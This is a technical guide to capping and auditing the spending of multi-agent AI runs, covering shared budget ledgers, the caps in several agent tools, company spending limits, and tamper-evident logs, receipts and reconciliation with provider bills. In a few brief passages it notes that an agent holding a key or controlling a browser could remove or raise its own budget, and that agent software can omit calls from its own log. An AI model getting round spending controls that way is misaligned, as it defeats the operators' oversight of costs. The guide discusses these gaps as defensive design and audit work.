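These meters can fit under one root budget in two ways. The operator can divide the budget in advance, for example by splitting $20 into $5 for model calls, $12 for rented computers and $3 for purchases. The meters can then work separately, as with allotments for subagents, but some money may go unused. With this split, the broker would refuse the $13 lease even if the run had spent nothing.

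The other way is to keep one sum and have every meter reserve from it. The $13 lease now fits:

| After this step | Free | Reserved | Spent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls settle at $2 | 18.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| Broker reserves $13 for a machine | 5.00 | 13.00 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| Payment service reserves $3 for an order | 2.00 | 16.00 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| Machine stops after one hour | 10.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 20.00 |

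When the machine stops, its $4 cost is known, so the broker can release $8 immediately. It keeps the $1 for storage and data transfer reserved until the cloud bill arrives, which may be a day later. The $3 for the order also stays reserved until the seller collects the money.

Like a shared pool for agents, a single sum makes every meter depend on the ledger, so the agents can't buy anything while the ledger is unreachable. Zhang also points out that if the accounting fails after an action with effects outside the system, such as a purchase, the system can't undo it. Agent libOS therefore keeps the unresolved reservation for the recovery process to settle.

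Resources that don't produce a bill are better kept out of the sum. Memory, the number of processes and processor time on the owner's machine can have separate limits, as in the vector budgets described earlier, and control groups can enforce these limits locally. Processor time on a rented machine is also better left out of the sum, because the lease already covers it and charging for it again would make the ledger show more spending than the cloud provider bills.

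## Caps in current agent tools and company policies

Most people who run agents rely on their tool's built-in cap. As of late 2026, these caps usually cover subagents, but they are simpler than the ledgers described so far. They add up what a run has already spent and stop it once the total reaches the limit, so a run can end over its cap.

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes the limits in the Claude Agent SDK, which runs agents inside a developer's own program. Anthropic's *Session budgets* covers agents that Anthropic hosts, and Docker's *Budget* covers Docker's agent software. The fullest account of Codex's rollout budget is *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, a post on Vaughan's independent blog (2026) that draws on OpenAI's code changes. The last row of the table is based on the subagent settings of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

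| Tool | Does the cap include subagents? | When does the software check? | What happens after a restart? | What happens to running agents at the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Yes | After each model reply | A resumed session gets the full cap again | Background subagents stop and the query ends |
| Anthropic's hosted sessions | Yes | Before each model request | The platform keeps the total with the session | Each finishes its current request, then pauses |
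| Codex rollout budget | Yes | After each model reply | Vaughan reports only that a forked session starts at zero | Each finishes its current reply, then aborts |
| Docker's agent | Yes | Between turns | The count starts again at zero | The run stops at the next turn boundary |
| OpenClaw | Its subagent settings limit depth, numbers and time, not money | – | – | – |

None of the four spending caps reserves money for the next call, so spending can exceed any of them, as described earlier for late checks.

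### The cap in the Claude Agent SDK

A developer sets this cap with the max_budget_usd option. Without it, a query has no spending limit. A query is one call from the developer's program to the SDK, and it can involve many steps and subagents. When spending reaches the cap, Claude Code, which the SDK runs, blocks new subagents, stops those still running in the background and ends the query with an error. According to Anthropic, this requires Claude Code 2.1.217 or later, so an older version may accept the same setting but enforce it less fully.

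Spending can exceed the cap by the cost of the reply that crosses it, plus whatever running subagents spend before they stop. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen set a 5-cent cap and requested a 5,000-word essay. The essay cost 15.2 cents, about three times the cap, because the tool checked spending only after the model had finished writing. This was a single test with a tiny cap.

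With larger caps, parallel subagents matter more to how far a query can overspend. Anthropic's example sets a $5 cap and allows five subagents at a time. If the main agent and all five subagents each have a call open that can cost 52 cents, like the Opus 5.5 call priced earlier, the query can cost just under $8.12 even if every agent stops after its current call.

Accounts of Claude Code's default nesting depth differ because Anthropic changed it. claudefa.st reports that Claude Code first allowed nested subagents in June 2026, up to five levels deep. Anthropic now gives the default as three levels below the main agent. Claude Code also has a default limit of 20 subagents at once, but it never refuses a new subagent in sessions that use a mode called ultracode.

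Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. Claude Code's standard instructions prohibit creating subagents unless someone asks for them. Anthropic still advises developers to set limits, because instructions influence the model's behavior but don't guarantee it.

### Gaps between the SDK's cap and its totals

When a query ends, the SDK reports its token use in the usage field and its cost in total_cost_usd. Only total_cost_usd includes subagents. In the ten-dollar run described earlier, the coordinator spent 60 cents and its subagents spent $6.60, so a developer who calculated the cost from usage would get 60 cents instead of $7.20. When a query stops at its cap, usage also omits the reply that exceeded the cap. Anthropic recommends a third field, modelUsage, for counting the tokens of a whole tree of agents.

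The cap relies on the SDK's cost estimates, so it limits estimated spending rather than the actual bill. An organisation can replace the built-in prices with its own table, but the estimate will still be wrong wherever the SDK doesn't account for a billing rule that applies.

A program can keep one query open and send it many messages. Spending accumulates across the messages until the program sends the /clear command, which starts a new conversation and resets the budget. With a $5 cap, a program that clears the conversation twice can spend $15, plus any overshoot. The reported total also resets, so to get the full amount, the developer has to add the last total reported before each /clear to the final one.

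Resuming a session resets the budget but not the reported total. Suppose a query spends $4.90, and a later query resumes its session with another $5 cap. The second query can spend a further $5 because the earlier spending doesn't count against its cap. Its total_cost_usd includes the earlier spending, so it can reach $9.90. A developer who adds the two results counts the first $4.90 twice and gets $14.80. Before version 2.1.277, a resumed session's total started at zero and adding the results was correct, so an upgrade could make a company's accounts wrong without causing any error.

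If Claude Code crashes, the final result may show zero tokens and zero cost. Any earlier result from the same query still holds the total up to that point. Without one, the developer can add up the usage in the individual replies, but this recovers only the main agent's input and cache tokens. The subagents' usage, all output tokens and the dollar cost are missing, although the provider still charges for the missing tokens.

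Developers who need a cap that survives all this have to keep the total outside the SDK. Their program can record each query's cost and cap the next query at what remains, or it can send the calls through a gateway, such as LiteLLM, that has a budget for each session. After a crash, it is safest to count the crashed query's whole cap, plus its possible overshoot, as spent until the provider's figures arrive.

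### Anthropic's hosted sessions

Anthropic tracks spending itself for agents that run on its own servers. All the agents in a session share one budget. Before each model request, the platform compares that budget with the list price of everything the session has used, including tokens, web searches and running time. A session can exceed its budget by at most one request per agent. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent cap pauses at 53 cents.

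While paused, the session keeps its history and sandbox. It accepts results from tools that were already running but rejects new instructions. If someone raises the budget above what the session has spent, the agents resume automatically. A single request can also remove the budget, and nobody can add one to that session afterwards, so the agents shouldn't hold a key that lets them remove it.

Because the platform counts spending at list prices, a session with a $10 cap pauses when a customer with a 20% discount has been billed about $8. A deployment for scheduled or repeated work can start many sessions, and Anthropic copies the deployment's budget to each one. A deployment with a $20 budget that starts 50 sessions can therefore spend $1,000.

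### Codex's rollout budget

In May 2026, OpenAI's documented settings for Codex subagents limited threads, depth and time, but not spending. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gave the same defaults in June. The time limit applies to batch jobs, in which Codex creates one worker for each row of a file. Each worker can run for up to 30 minutes by default, so a file with 1,000 rows allows 500 hours of agent time.

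The rollout budget, which is off by default, adds a cap on tokens for the whole tree. According to Vaughan, Codex keeps one count for all threads, typically counting each output token as 1 and each input token as 0.1. A reply with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would add 2,000 to the count. Once the count reaches the limit, each thread finishes its current reply and aborts. The threads can't have separate shares of the budget.

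Weighted tokens are only a rough substitute for money. The Opus 5.5 call priced earlier has 63,500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, so it would count as 7,850 weighted tokens. It costs 5.9 cents if most of the input is in the cache and 34.7 cents if the cache has expired. If Codex weights cached input like other input, a limit of 200,000 would allow 25 such calls, costing about $1.50 to $8.70. OpenAI's prices differ from Anthropic's, but the same problem arises wherever cached input is cheaper.

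Vaughan suggests an input weight of zero for automated software tests. That would be a poor setting for most agents, because the old text they resend at every step would not be counted.

Vaughan wrote in August that the feature arrived that month in version 0.150.0-alpha, but a July post by Vaughan (2026) already describes it in version 0.142.5, with both weights set to 1. An operator should set the weights explicitly and test the cap with a very low limit first.

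### Docker and OpenClaw

Docker lets developers limit how much money, how many tokens and how much working time a run can use. They can also create named budgets for particular agents. According to Docker, agents that list the same budget share it, so creating more of them doesn't raise the limit.

When any budget runs out, the whole run stops, so a named budget doesn't protect the other branches. In Docker's example, a research agent has its own budget of one minute of working time. If it uses up that minute, the root agent stops too, even if there is plenty of money left.

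Docker keeps its counts in memory, so restarting the server resets a session's budget, even if the old conversation is reloaded. If a model has no known price, Docker adds nothing to the spending total for it and continues the run with a warning. Anthropic's hosted sessions won't start with such a model.

By default, OpenClaw allows five levels of subagents, five active children for each agent and eight subagents running at once. A full tree would have 3,906 agents. Even eight subagents, each making a 6.9-cent call every ten seconds, would cost about $199 an hour. To limit spending, an operator can put a gateway in front of OpenClaw or set a limit with the provider.

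### How companies set limits

Companies usually limit what each employee can spend, and the amounts vary widely. Apple reportedly limits engineers to $200 a day. That comes to $4,200 over 21 working days, nearly three times Uber's monthly limit for each coding tool.

Databricks found that 500 to 1,000 people a month were hitting a uniform limit. It replaced that limit with a small daily cap, which a person can raise with one click, and a monthly cap, which can be raised only with a second person's approval. This arrangement is sensible because the daily cap stops an unattended agent until someone notices, but delays a person doing expensive work on purpose by only a few seconds. The monthly cap limits the total.

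A daily cap has to be fairly small to catch a runaway agent. The compaction loop in Khan's catalogue cost about $59 a day for four days. A daily limit of $200 would never have stopped it, but a limit of $50 would have stopped it on the first day and given the user a reason to look at what the program was doing.

Daily caps reset, so a loop that runs from Friday evening to Monday morning under a $50 daily cap can spend $200 over the four days. A run that hits the cap should therefore stay stopped until its owner restarts it. Raising the cap should require a person to log in with credentials that the agents can't use, because an agent that controls a browser could otherwise raise it itself.

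A limit for each person doesn't replace a root budget for each run. With only a personal limit, one faulty run can use up an engineer's $200 and block the rest of the day's work. The same run would leave $180 if it had a root budget of $20.

### Choosing the size of a cap

Any cap low enough to be useful will stop some runs that would have succeeded. Costs vary so much between runs of the same task that a single trial run is a poor guide for setting one. A better method is to collect the costs of many past runs of the same kind and work out which ones different caps would have stopped.

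Suppose a company has records of 100 runs. Sixty cost $2 each, 25 cost $4, 10 cost $8 and 4 cost $15. The last run got stuck in a loop and cost $120 without finishing. The results below assume that a run stops exactly at its cap and that a stopped run produces nothing useful.

| Cap | Runs that finish | Total spending | Cost of each extra finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 85 | $280 | – |
| $8 | 95 | $340 | $6.00 |
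| $15 | 99 | $375 | $8.75 |
| None | 99 | $480 | No extra runs finish |

The $4 cap gives the lowest average cost per finished run, about $3.29, but it stops 15 runs. Raising the cap from $8 to $15 is worthwhile if a finished task is worth more than $8.75. Removing the cap costs another $105 and gains nothing.

Records collected under an old cap can understate how much money runs need, because a run stopped at $8 is recorded as an $8 run even if it needed more to finish. The company should therefore use a generous cap for its first measurements. It should also check whether the expensive runs produced better results.

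The number entered in the tool then needs an allowance for overshoot. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, a September post by Vaughan (2026), suggests

limit = expected total + threads × largest response.

This makes the run less likely to stop before it finishes, but it also raises the most the run can spend. Someone with a firm ceiling has to set the limit lower instead, as with any late check. If the ceiling is 500,000 weighted tokens and there are five threads that can each use 20,000 per call, the limit should be 400,000.

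### Stopping early enough to save the work

The tools differ in how easily someone can continue a stopped run. A hosted Anthropic session pauses and keeps its state. The Claude Agent SDK ends the query, but the developer can resume the session. Docker doesn't offer to continue after a budget stop, so the user has to edit the configuration to raise the limit.

Subagents are the most likely agents to lose work, because the parent normally receives only their final message. A subagent that stops just before writing its report may have spent $3 and returned nothing. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, so a person can still look for the findings there. A simple precaution is to have subagents save their results to a file as they work.

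The software should start winding down a run before it reaches its cap. Suppose a coordinator has three subagents and a $10 cap, and any call can cost up to 52 cents. Each subagent may have a call open and will need another to write its report. The coordinator needs two calls to combine the reports. These eight calls could cost up to $4.16, so the software should stop assigning new work when spending reaches $5.84.

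The $4.16 covers the worst case, and actual spending may be much lower. If the eight calls cost 6.9 cents each, they total 55 cents. Once the open calls have settled, the software can assign more work if enough money is left. Making fewer calls at once or lowering their output limits would reduce the amount held back.

Step limits also need to leave room for the final answer. Anthropic tells developers to count one turn for each round of tool calls and one more for the final answer. Without that extra turn, the agent can do all the work and stop before reporting it.

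### Telling agents how much is left

An agent that knows its remaining budget might choose steps that use fewer tokens or finish sooner. Codex includes the number of weighted tokens left in the first request of every thread and sends reminders as the budget shrinks. In one of Vaughan's examples, a run with a million tokens gets reminders at 500,000, 200,000, 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000. Codex also adds a reminder after compaction, so the summary doesn't remove this information.

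With reminders, an agent no longer has to forecast how many tokens the whole task will use, but it still has to judge whether the remaining tokens will cover its next steps. Vaughan's argument that reminders avoid relying on models' poor predictions of their own token use is therefore only partly true.

A shared balance can also mislead subagents. If eight subagents each see that 200,000 tokens remain, each may plan to use most of them, although an equal share would be 25,000. Giving each subagent its own allotment would provide it with a more useful number.

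The experiments described earlier don't show whether such information helps on its own, because Ye and Tan combined budget updates with a lower limit on rounds of work, and TokenOps also switched to cheaper models.

A better test would give two groups of agents the same models, tasks and limits, but show the remaining budget to only one group. It would also have to measure how much work each group completed, because an agent that gives up early also spends less.

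## Counters and logs that an outsider can trust

The totals that agent tools display can reset, leave out subagents or disappear in a crash. An outsider who wants to know what a run spent needs a record of every event that changed its budget and a way to tell whether anyone has edited that record.

### The records needed to rebuild a run

Eight kinds of record are enough. Each one also states the run, the agent, the time and its position in the log.

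| Record | What it contains | What an outsider couldn't determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget issued | Amount, unit and the person who approved it | What the limit was |
| Agent created | The new agent and its parent | Which branch a call belongs to |
| Allotment moved or returned | Sender, recipient and amount | Whether each agent stayed within its share |
| Reservation | Operation, attempt number and maximum charge | Whether the software set money aside before the call |
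| Dispatch | Operation, attempt number and the gateway's sequence number | Which unanswered calls may have cost money |
| Settlement | Operation, attempt number, usage and charge | How much the run spent |
| Refusal | Amount requested, balance and reason | Whether the cap ever stopped a call |
| Limit changed | Old limit, new limit and the person who changed it | Whether the run kept its original cap |

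The attempt number distinguishes a retry from a duplicate record. Two settlements of 6.9 cents for the same operation are two charges if their attempt numbers are 1 and 2, but one charge recorded twice if both numbers are 1. A call in doubt has a dispatch record but no settlement record. If the operator later releases or writes off the money, a settlement record with that outcome closes the call.

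Developers can easily forget to log refusals, since a refused call uses none of the budget. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, requires signed receipts for denied and deferred actions as well as allowed ones. If someone approved an action, the receipt must include that person's identity and decision.

A record of who approved an action is only as reliable as the system that made it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the company's authorization server has no matching permission. The log shows only that the window registered a confirmation under that user's account. For the same reason, the system where a person logs in to change a limit should record the change, including the exact new amount.

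### One settlement record

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a receipt for a completed call ties together the operation, the root budget, a hash of the request, the receiver, the gateway's acceptance number and the complete charge, all under one signature. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. A settlement record in the ledger needs much the same fields, plus the usage figures that explain the charge. This sample covers the 6.9-cent Opus 5.5 call priced earlier, with amounts in millionths of a dollar:

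```
{
  "seq": 4127,
  "type": "settlement",
  "time": "2026-11-03T10:15:42Z",
  "run": "run-58",
  "agent": "A1",
  "operation": "op-311",
  "attempt": 1,
  "gateway_seq": 266,
  "provider_request": "req-7c2e",
  "model": "claude-opus-5.5",
  "price_table": "sha256:a41f...",
  "uncached_input": 500,
  "cache_write": 3000,
  "cache_read": 60000,
  "output": 1500,
  "searches": 1,
  "reserved": 520000,
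  "charged": 69000,
  "prev_hash": "18f2...",
  "signature": "5ab0..."
}
```

Anyone with the price table can recalculate the charge from these usage figures. The price_table field holds a hash of the table that the software used. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a similar field for the policy behind a decision. It specifies exactly how to compute the hash from the policy files, so that an outsider can check that the files match it. The operator should likewise give the auditor the price table itself.

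The sample uses whole numbers for money because a signature covers exact characters, and programs don't all write fractions the same way. Another IETF draft, *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), recommends whole numbers in a small unit for this reason.

### Counters that rise and balances that move

The ledger should also publish running figures, so that an auditor can compare its state at two moments without replaying every record. These figures include counters that only rise, such as the total charged, the number of calls attempted and the number refused, and balances that can rise or fall, such as the money that is free or reserved.

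A balance can hide spending. Suppose the ten-dollar run has spent $7.20 and has $2.80 left. If someone then raises the limit by $5.00 and the agents spend another $5.00, the balance is $2.80 again. The counters show both changes, because the total issued has risen from $10.00 to $15.00 and the total charged from $7.20 to $12.20.

A counter of total charges can hide how close spending is to the cap. If the total is $7.20 against a $10 cap, but six calls with reservations of 40 cents each are in doubt, the provider may already have charged up to $2.40 more, which only the quarantined balance shows.

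Counts of calls also provide a simple check, because every attempt must have exactly one status:

attempted = refused + open + in doubt + settled + released + written off.

If the ledger reports 120 attempts and the categories add up to 117, three calls have no recorded outcome.

The ledger should add refunds to a separate counter of credits instead of subtracting them from the total charged, so that a fall in any counter always indicates a restart or an error. Some tools' counters, including Docker's, reset on a restart, so each published reading should include the time when its counter started.

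### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many programs use to report what they are doing. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for the details of model calls, so different tools can read the same data. Versions published up to early 2026 were still labelled as in development and covered model calls much better than budgets.

| Information | In the conventions for generative AI? |
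|---|---|
| Model, output limit, input tokens and output tokens | Yes |
| Agent and its parent | An agent identifier, with the parent usually visible from how the recorded steps nest |
| Attempt number | No, but the separate conventions for web requests count resends |
| Charge in money and price table | No |
| Allotments, reservations, budget refusals and limit changes | No |

An operator can add custom fields for the missing items, although other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them. A larger problem is that telemetry is built for finding faults. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and the reporting software may discard data when it is overloaded. These gaps matter little when diagnosing slow calls, but an accurate spending total can't be calculated from a record with missing calls.

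It makes more sense to keep the ledger separate from the traces and link the two. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another IETF draft, gives each action record an optional field for an OpenTelemetry trace identifier. With that identifier, an investigator can go from a surprising charge to the steps that caused it.

### Hash chains

An ordinary database doesn't show whether someone has edited it. Zhang acknowledges this limitation in Agent libOS, where an administrator with direct access to the database can alter the evidence.

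A hash chain makes such edits visible because each record includes the hash of the one before it. Changing a single character of a record changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. In Sahu's draft, the hash covers the exact bytes of the previous record, including its signature, so an auditor can check the links without agreeing with the log's author on how to format the data.

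If someone changes the charge in record 4127 from 69,000 to 39,000, the record's signature no longer matches its content, and its hash no longer matches the value stored in record 4128. To hide the change, the forger needs the signing key and has to rewrite and re-sign every later record.

Whoever runs the log has that key, so the chain mainly protects against tampering by other people. It also can't reveal that the latest records are missing, since a chain with its end removed is still valid. This matters for a spending log because the last records would show a run going over its cap.

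A chain also needs a single writer. If 20 subagents each add a record after number 4127, the chain splits into 20 branches. The gateway should therefore write the records in the order it handles events. Signing them one at a time is fast enough. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reports a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to encrypt, sign and submit a receipt to a simulated log on a laptop, which would allow more than 2,000 receipts a second.

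### A Merkle tree of four records

To check an early record against the end of a hash chain, an auditor needs every record in between. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check that record with a few hashes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps expose wrongly issued website certificates, has used such trees since 2013.

Suppose a log has four records:

1. The operator issues a budget of $10.00.
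2. The coordinator reserves 52 cents.
3. The call settles at 6.9 cents.
4. The gateway refuses a later call.

Let H be the hash function. The software first hashes each record and then combines the hashes in pairs:

h₁ = H(0, record 1), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(1, h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(1, h₃, h₄)

root = H(1, h₁₂, h₃₄)

The 0 marks a record and the 1 marks a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. Changing any of the four records changes the root.

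An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For the settlement, the operator gives the auditor record 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor calculates h₃ from the record, then h₃₄ and then the root, and compares the result with the root they already have. They don't need to see the other three records. In a log of a million records, the proof contains at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. After three records, the third has no partner yet, so the root was

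old root = H(1, h₁₂, h₃).

An auditor who kept that root now receives h₁₂, h₃ and h₄. The first two must reproduce the old root, and all three must produce the new one. If the operator had changed record 1 in the meantime to show a budget of $15.00, h₁₂ would be different and no set of hashes would fit both roots.

### Checkpoints held by someone else

These proofs are useless if the operator can replace the root along with the records. The operator should therefore regularly sign a checkpoint stating the root, the number of records and the time, and send it to someone outside its control, such as a customer, an auditor or a public log service. The recipient learns how many records exist but not what they contain.

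The record count shows whether records are missing from the end of the log. If the last checkpoint gives a count of 212 and the operator later presents 209 records, three are missing. Sahu recommends a similar signed statement for hash chains but leaves it for a future version of the draft, because some intended users work without a network connection.

A checkpoint protects only the records that existed when the operator sent it. With hourly checkpoints, the operator can still rewrite up to an hour of spending records. A sensible schedule has one checkpoint just after the budget is issued, more at regular intervals, and one when the run ends. The first prevents anyone from claiming afterwards that the limit had always been higher.

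A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one that shows the customer a $10 budget and one that shows the auditor a $15 budget. Each log would pass every check on its own. The usual defence is for independent witnesses to sign each new root after confirming that it extends the last one they saw. The customer and auditor then accept only roots with enough witness signatures.

### Calls that nobody recorded

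Chains, trees and checkpoints show that nobody has altered the recorded entries. They don't show that the log contains every call.

Zhao proves this by comparing two cases, given here with figures adapted to the ten-dollar run. In the first, the run makes calls worth $7.20 and logs all of them. In the second, it makes the same calls plus a $4.00 call that its software never logs. The log is identical in both cases, including its signatures and checkpoints, so no method of reading it can establish that the run stayed under $10.

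An outsider can use an incomplete log to show that a run exceeded its cap. If the authentic settlements in it add up to $10.35, the run exceeded its $10 cap, because any missing charges would only raise the total.

Zhao also cites an experiment in *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues. The team inserted 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. The test was small, but its result for the omissions is what we would expect from the proof.

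Sequence numbers reveal some missing log entries. The gateway gives each request in a run the next number when it accepts the request, before forwarding it. If the log contains 265 and 267 but not 266, request 266 is missing. Each run needs its own numbering, because otherwise calls from other runs would also leave gaps. The gateway has to assign the number on acceptance because if the logging program assigned it later, a call that the program skipped would leave no gap.

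Emirdag's draft requires sequence numbers and an independent custodian who holds the log and checks its continuity. But the agent's operator creates the records, so if the operator never creates a record for an action, the sequence shows no gap. A gateway that the operator controls has the same weakness. Its sequence numbers reveal lost records and misbehaving agents, but a dishonest operator could alter the gateway itself.

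An auditor needs a count from someone else to rule out that kind of omission. For model calls, the provider counts requests for billing, and the auditor can compare that count with the log.

### Receipts from the service that did the work

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software running the agent issues exactly one signed receipt for each tool call. The receipts reveal when a model invents a call or fails to mention one. As Figuera points out, they don't protect against a dishonest operator, who controls the signing software.

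Figuera's own protocol, Sello, has the called service sign instead. The agent's access token contains the owner's public encryption key. After a call, the service writes a receipt, encrypts it with that key, signs it and adds it to a public Merkle log. The owner later searches the log for receipts with the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents. The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt because they don't have the service's signing key.

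Receipts add little overhead. Each is 467 bytes, and checking 100,000 would take about 32 seconds of processor time. The standard receipt records the type of action, its result and hashes of the input and output, but not the charge, so a model provider would have to add the token counts and the price.

Even a public log may not return every receipt. Figuera notes that if a log operator returns only 10 of 20 receipts, those 10 still pass every check. The owner can download and search the whole log, use several logs, or require a signed statement that a search result is complete, though Sello doesn't yet support such statements. If an agent uses a different token, its receipts won't appear in the search.

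The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera reported in May 2026 that none had adopted Sello.

### What the records reveal

An auditor can recalculate a bill without seeing prompts or answers. The sample settlement contains only counts, identifiers and hashes, which are enough to account for the charge to the millionth of a dollar. Sahu recommends leaving prompts, message texts and personal data out of receipts, since receipts go to outsiders and last longer than ordinary logs. Farley's draft forbids prompts and tool arguments in receipts.

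Without the text, however, the auditor has to accept the token counts. They can confirm that 60,000 cached tokens cost 1.2 cents, but not that the prompt contained 60,000 cached tokens. If the ledger also stores a hash of each prompt, the operator can later show the auditor a few selected prompts, and the auditor can use the hashes to check whether anyone has changed them.

Emirdag's draft lets operators replace a sensitive field with its SHA-256 hash, but this can expose a value that is short or easy to guess. Someone who suspects that the field contains one of 500 company names can hash all 500 and look for a match. Farley's draft guards against this by adding at least 16 random bytes, called a salt, to each field before hashing. The operator can then disclose one field by revealing its value, its salt and an inclusion proof, while the other fields stay hidden.

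Counts alone can also reveal how many agents a company runs, when they work and which models they use. A sudden increase of 125,000 input tokens suggests that an agent has read a long document, and if that document is public and its length is unusual, the exact count could identify it. In Sello, the contents of receipts are encrypted, but anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts share a token. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a paper on checking agents' claims against their tool use, warns about linkable identifiers and calls for access controls and limits on how long companies keep such logs.

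Farley's draft is meant to hide the budget. Its spending receipt shows the amount spent and which of four bands the share of the budget used falls into, such as under 25% or 25% to 75%. It leaves out the limit, the organisation and the agent. But someone who could link the receipts from one run and saw the share pass 25% after $2.50 of spending could guess that the limit was about $10. Without those links, an auditor can't total the run's spending.

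Rounding the counts would protect more information but make it impossible to check the charges exactly. For a spending audit, it is usually better to give the auditor the full records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the checkpoints.

### How mature the proposals are

Most of the proposals date from 2026. The IETF drafts by Farley, Sahu and Emirdag, and the three described below, are individual submissions. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines hash-chained records with optional signatures. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) separates the claim that an action had a physical effect from the other claims a receipt can support. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how users, agents and services could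 each record their own part of a task under shared identifiers.

| Proposal | Most useful part for a spending log | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Farley | Receipts for spending decisions and for starting subagents | Individual draft, revised in August |
| Sahu | A simple chain that works without a network | Individual draft from August, used in one vendor's software |
| Emirdag | Sequence numbers and an independent custodian | Individual draft from April, due to expire on 15 October |
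| Sharif | Standard fields for agents and outcomes | Individual draft, revised in August |
| Toraman | Receipts designed for independent log services | Individual draft, revised in August |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Delegation records in a store separate from the agent | Individual draft, revised in September |
| Figuera | Receipts signed by the called service | Working code, no reported adoption |

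None of these drafts is a standard, and agreement on one may take a while. In July, the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, according to its record of the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). Sahu reports four independent programs for checking receipts, but the list includes a tool for the vendor's own software, a self-checking export file and two modes of the same command-line auditor. Four programs from different organisations would be stronger evidence of wide support.

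*AI Identity Management System*, a related draft on identity for AI agents, is further along because an IETF working group has adopted it. According to Zhao, it requires audit records that reveal tampering, but its seven minimum fields include the requested action without the action's arguments. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that an agent made a payment, without recording the amount.

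The law doesn't fill this gap. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and many agents won't count as high-risk.

The underlying parts are much more mature than the agent formats. Certificate Transparency's trees have been in use for years, and in June 2026 the IETF published RFC 9943, a general design for services that log signed statements and issue receipts for them. An operator can build a spending log from these parts today, but has to define the fields for reservations, settlements and limit changes itself.

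## Auditing a run, from its ledger to the provider's meter

After B's late charge, the ledger of the ten-dollar run shows $7.55 spent and $2.45 available. To check these figures, an auditor adds up the ledger, matches its charges to the gateway's records, and compares the result with what the provider billed.

### Adding up the ledger

The auditor works out each agent's balance from the individual records instead of copying the final figures.

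| Agent | Received | Passed on or returned | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 10.80 | 9.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| A | 3.20 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| A1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| B | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| C | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Whole run | | | 7.55 | 2.45 |

The coordinator's $10.80 is the original budget plus the 80 cents that A and C returned. No calls are open or in doubt, so the money spent and the money available must total $10.00, and they do.

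The auditor replays the records in order and checks after each one that spent, reserved and quarantined money together stay within the original $10. A correct final total doesn't prove that the cap held throughout the run, because someone could have raised the limit for an hour and lowered it again. The replay also shows whether every call had a reservation before it was sent, and whether any charge exceeded its reservation.

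### Matching charges to gateway records

If the gateway accepted 110 requests for this run, the ledger should contain exactly one charge for each. Comparing totals isn't enough to check this. If two calls cost 6.9 cents each and the ledger lists one twice and omits the other, the total is still correct and every signature valid.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, a November preprint, turn this into a rule. If N(c) is the number of charges with call identifier c, then

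N(c) = 1 if the provider accepted call c, and N(c) = 0 otherwise.

The TokenProv system has both sides sign a record and keep a copy whenever a call passes from the agent's software to the gateway, or from the gateway to the provider. If the gateway leaves a call off the bill, the provider can give its copy directly to the auditor.

The team tested TokenProv against an attacker who could sign false records with valid keys. A log that checked only the authenticity of individual records accepted the first false bill in all 100 attempts. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 false bills and records, and so did a simpler version that kept the paired signatures and the matching rule but left out the checks on the provider's own counting. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit at this step from careful matching.

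Matching the records fails when the parties who keep them collude. When the agent's software and the gateway worked together to hide a call, the auditor accepted the result in all 500 trials. The operator of the ten-dollar run controls both, so the auditor also needs the provider's figures.

### Tracing a 25-cent difference

Suppose the provider's usage report shows $7.80. The auditor first checks that this figure and the ledger total cover the same accounts and the same hours in the same time zone, and that both exclude tax and credits. If several runs shared one provider key, the auditor has to match request identifiers or reconcile all of those runs together.

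The next step is to compare requests, tokens and prices separately, because each likely cause leaves a different pattern.

| Cause | Requests | Tokens | Where the 25 cents appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call outside the gateway | Provider 111, gateway 110 | Provider has more | In one request that the gateway never handled |
| An unrecorded retry | Provider 111, gateway 110 | Provider has more | In one request that repeats another |
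| A price change | 110 in both | The same | Spread over every request after the change |

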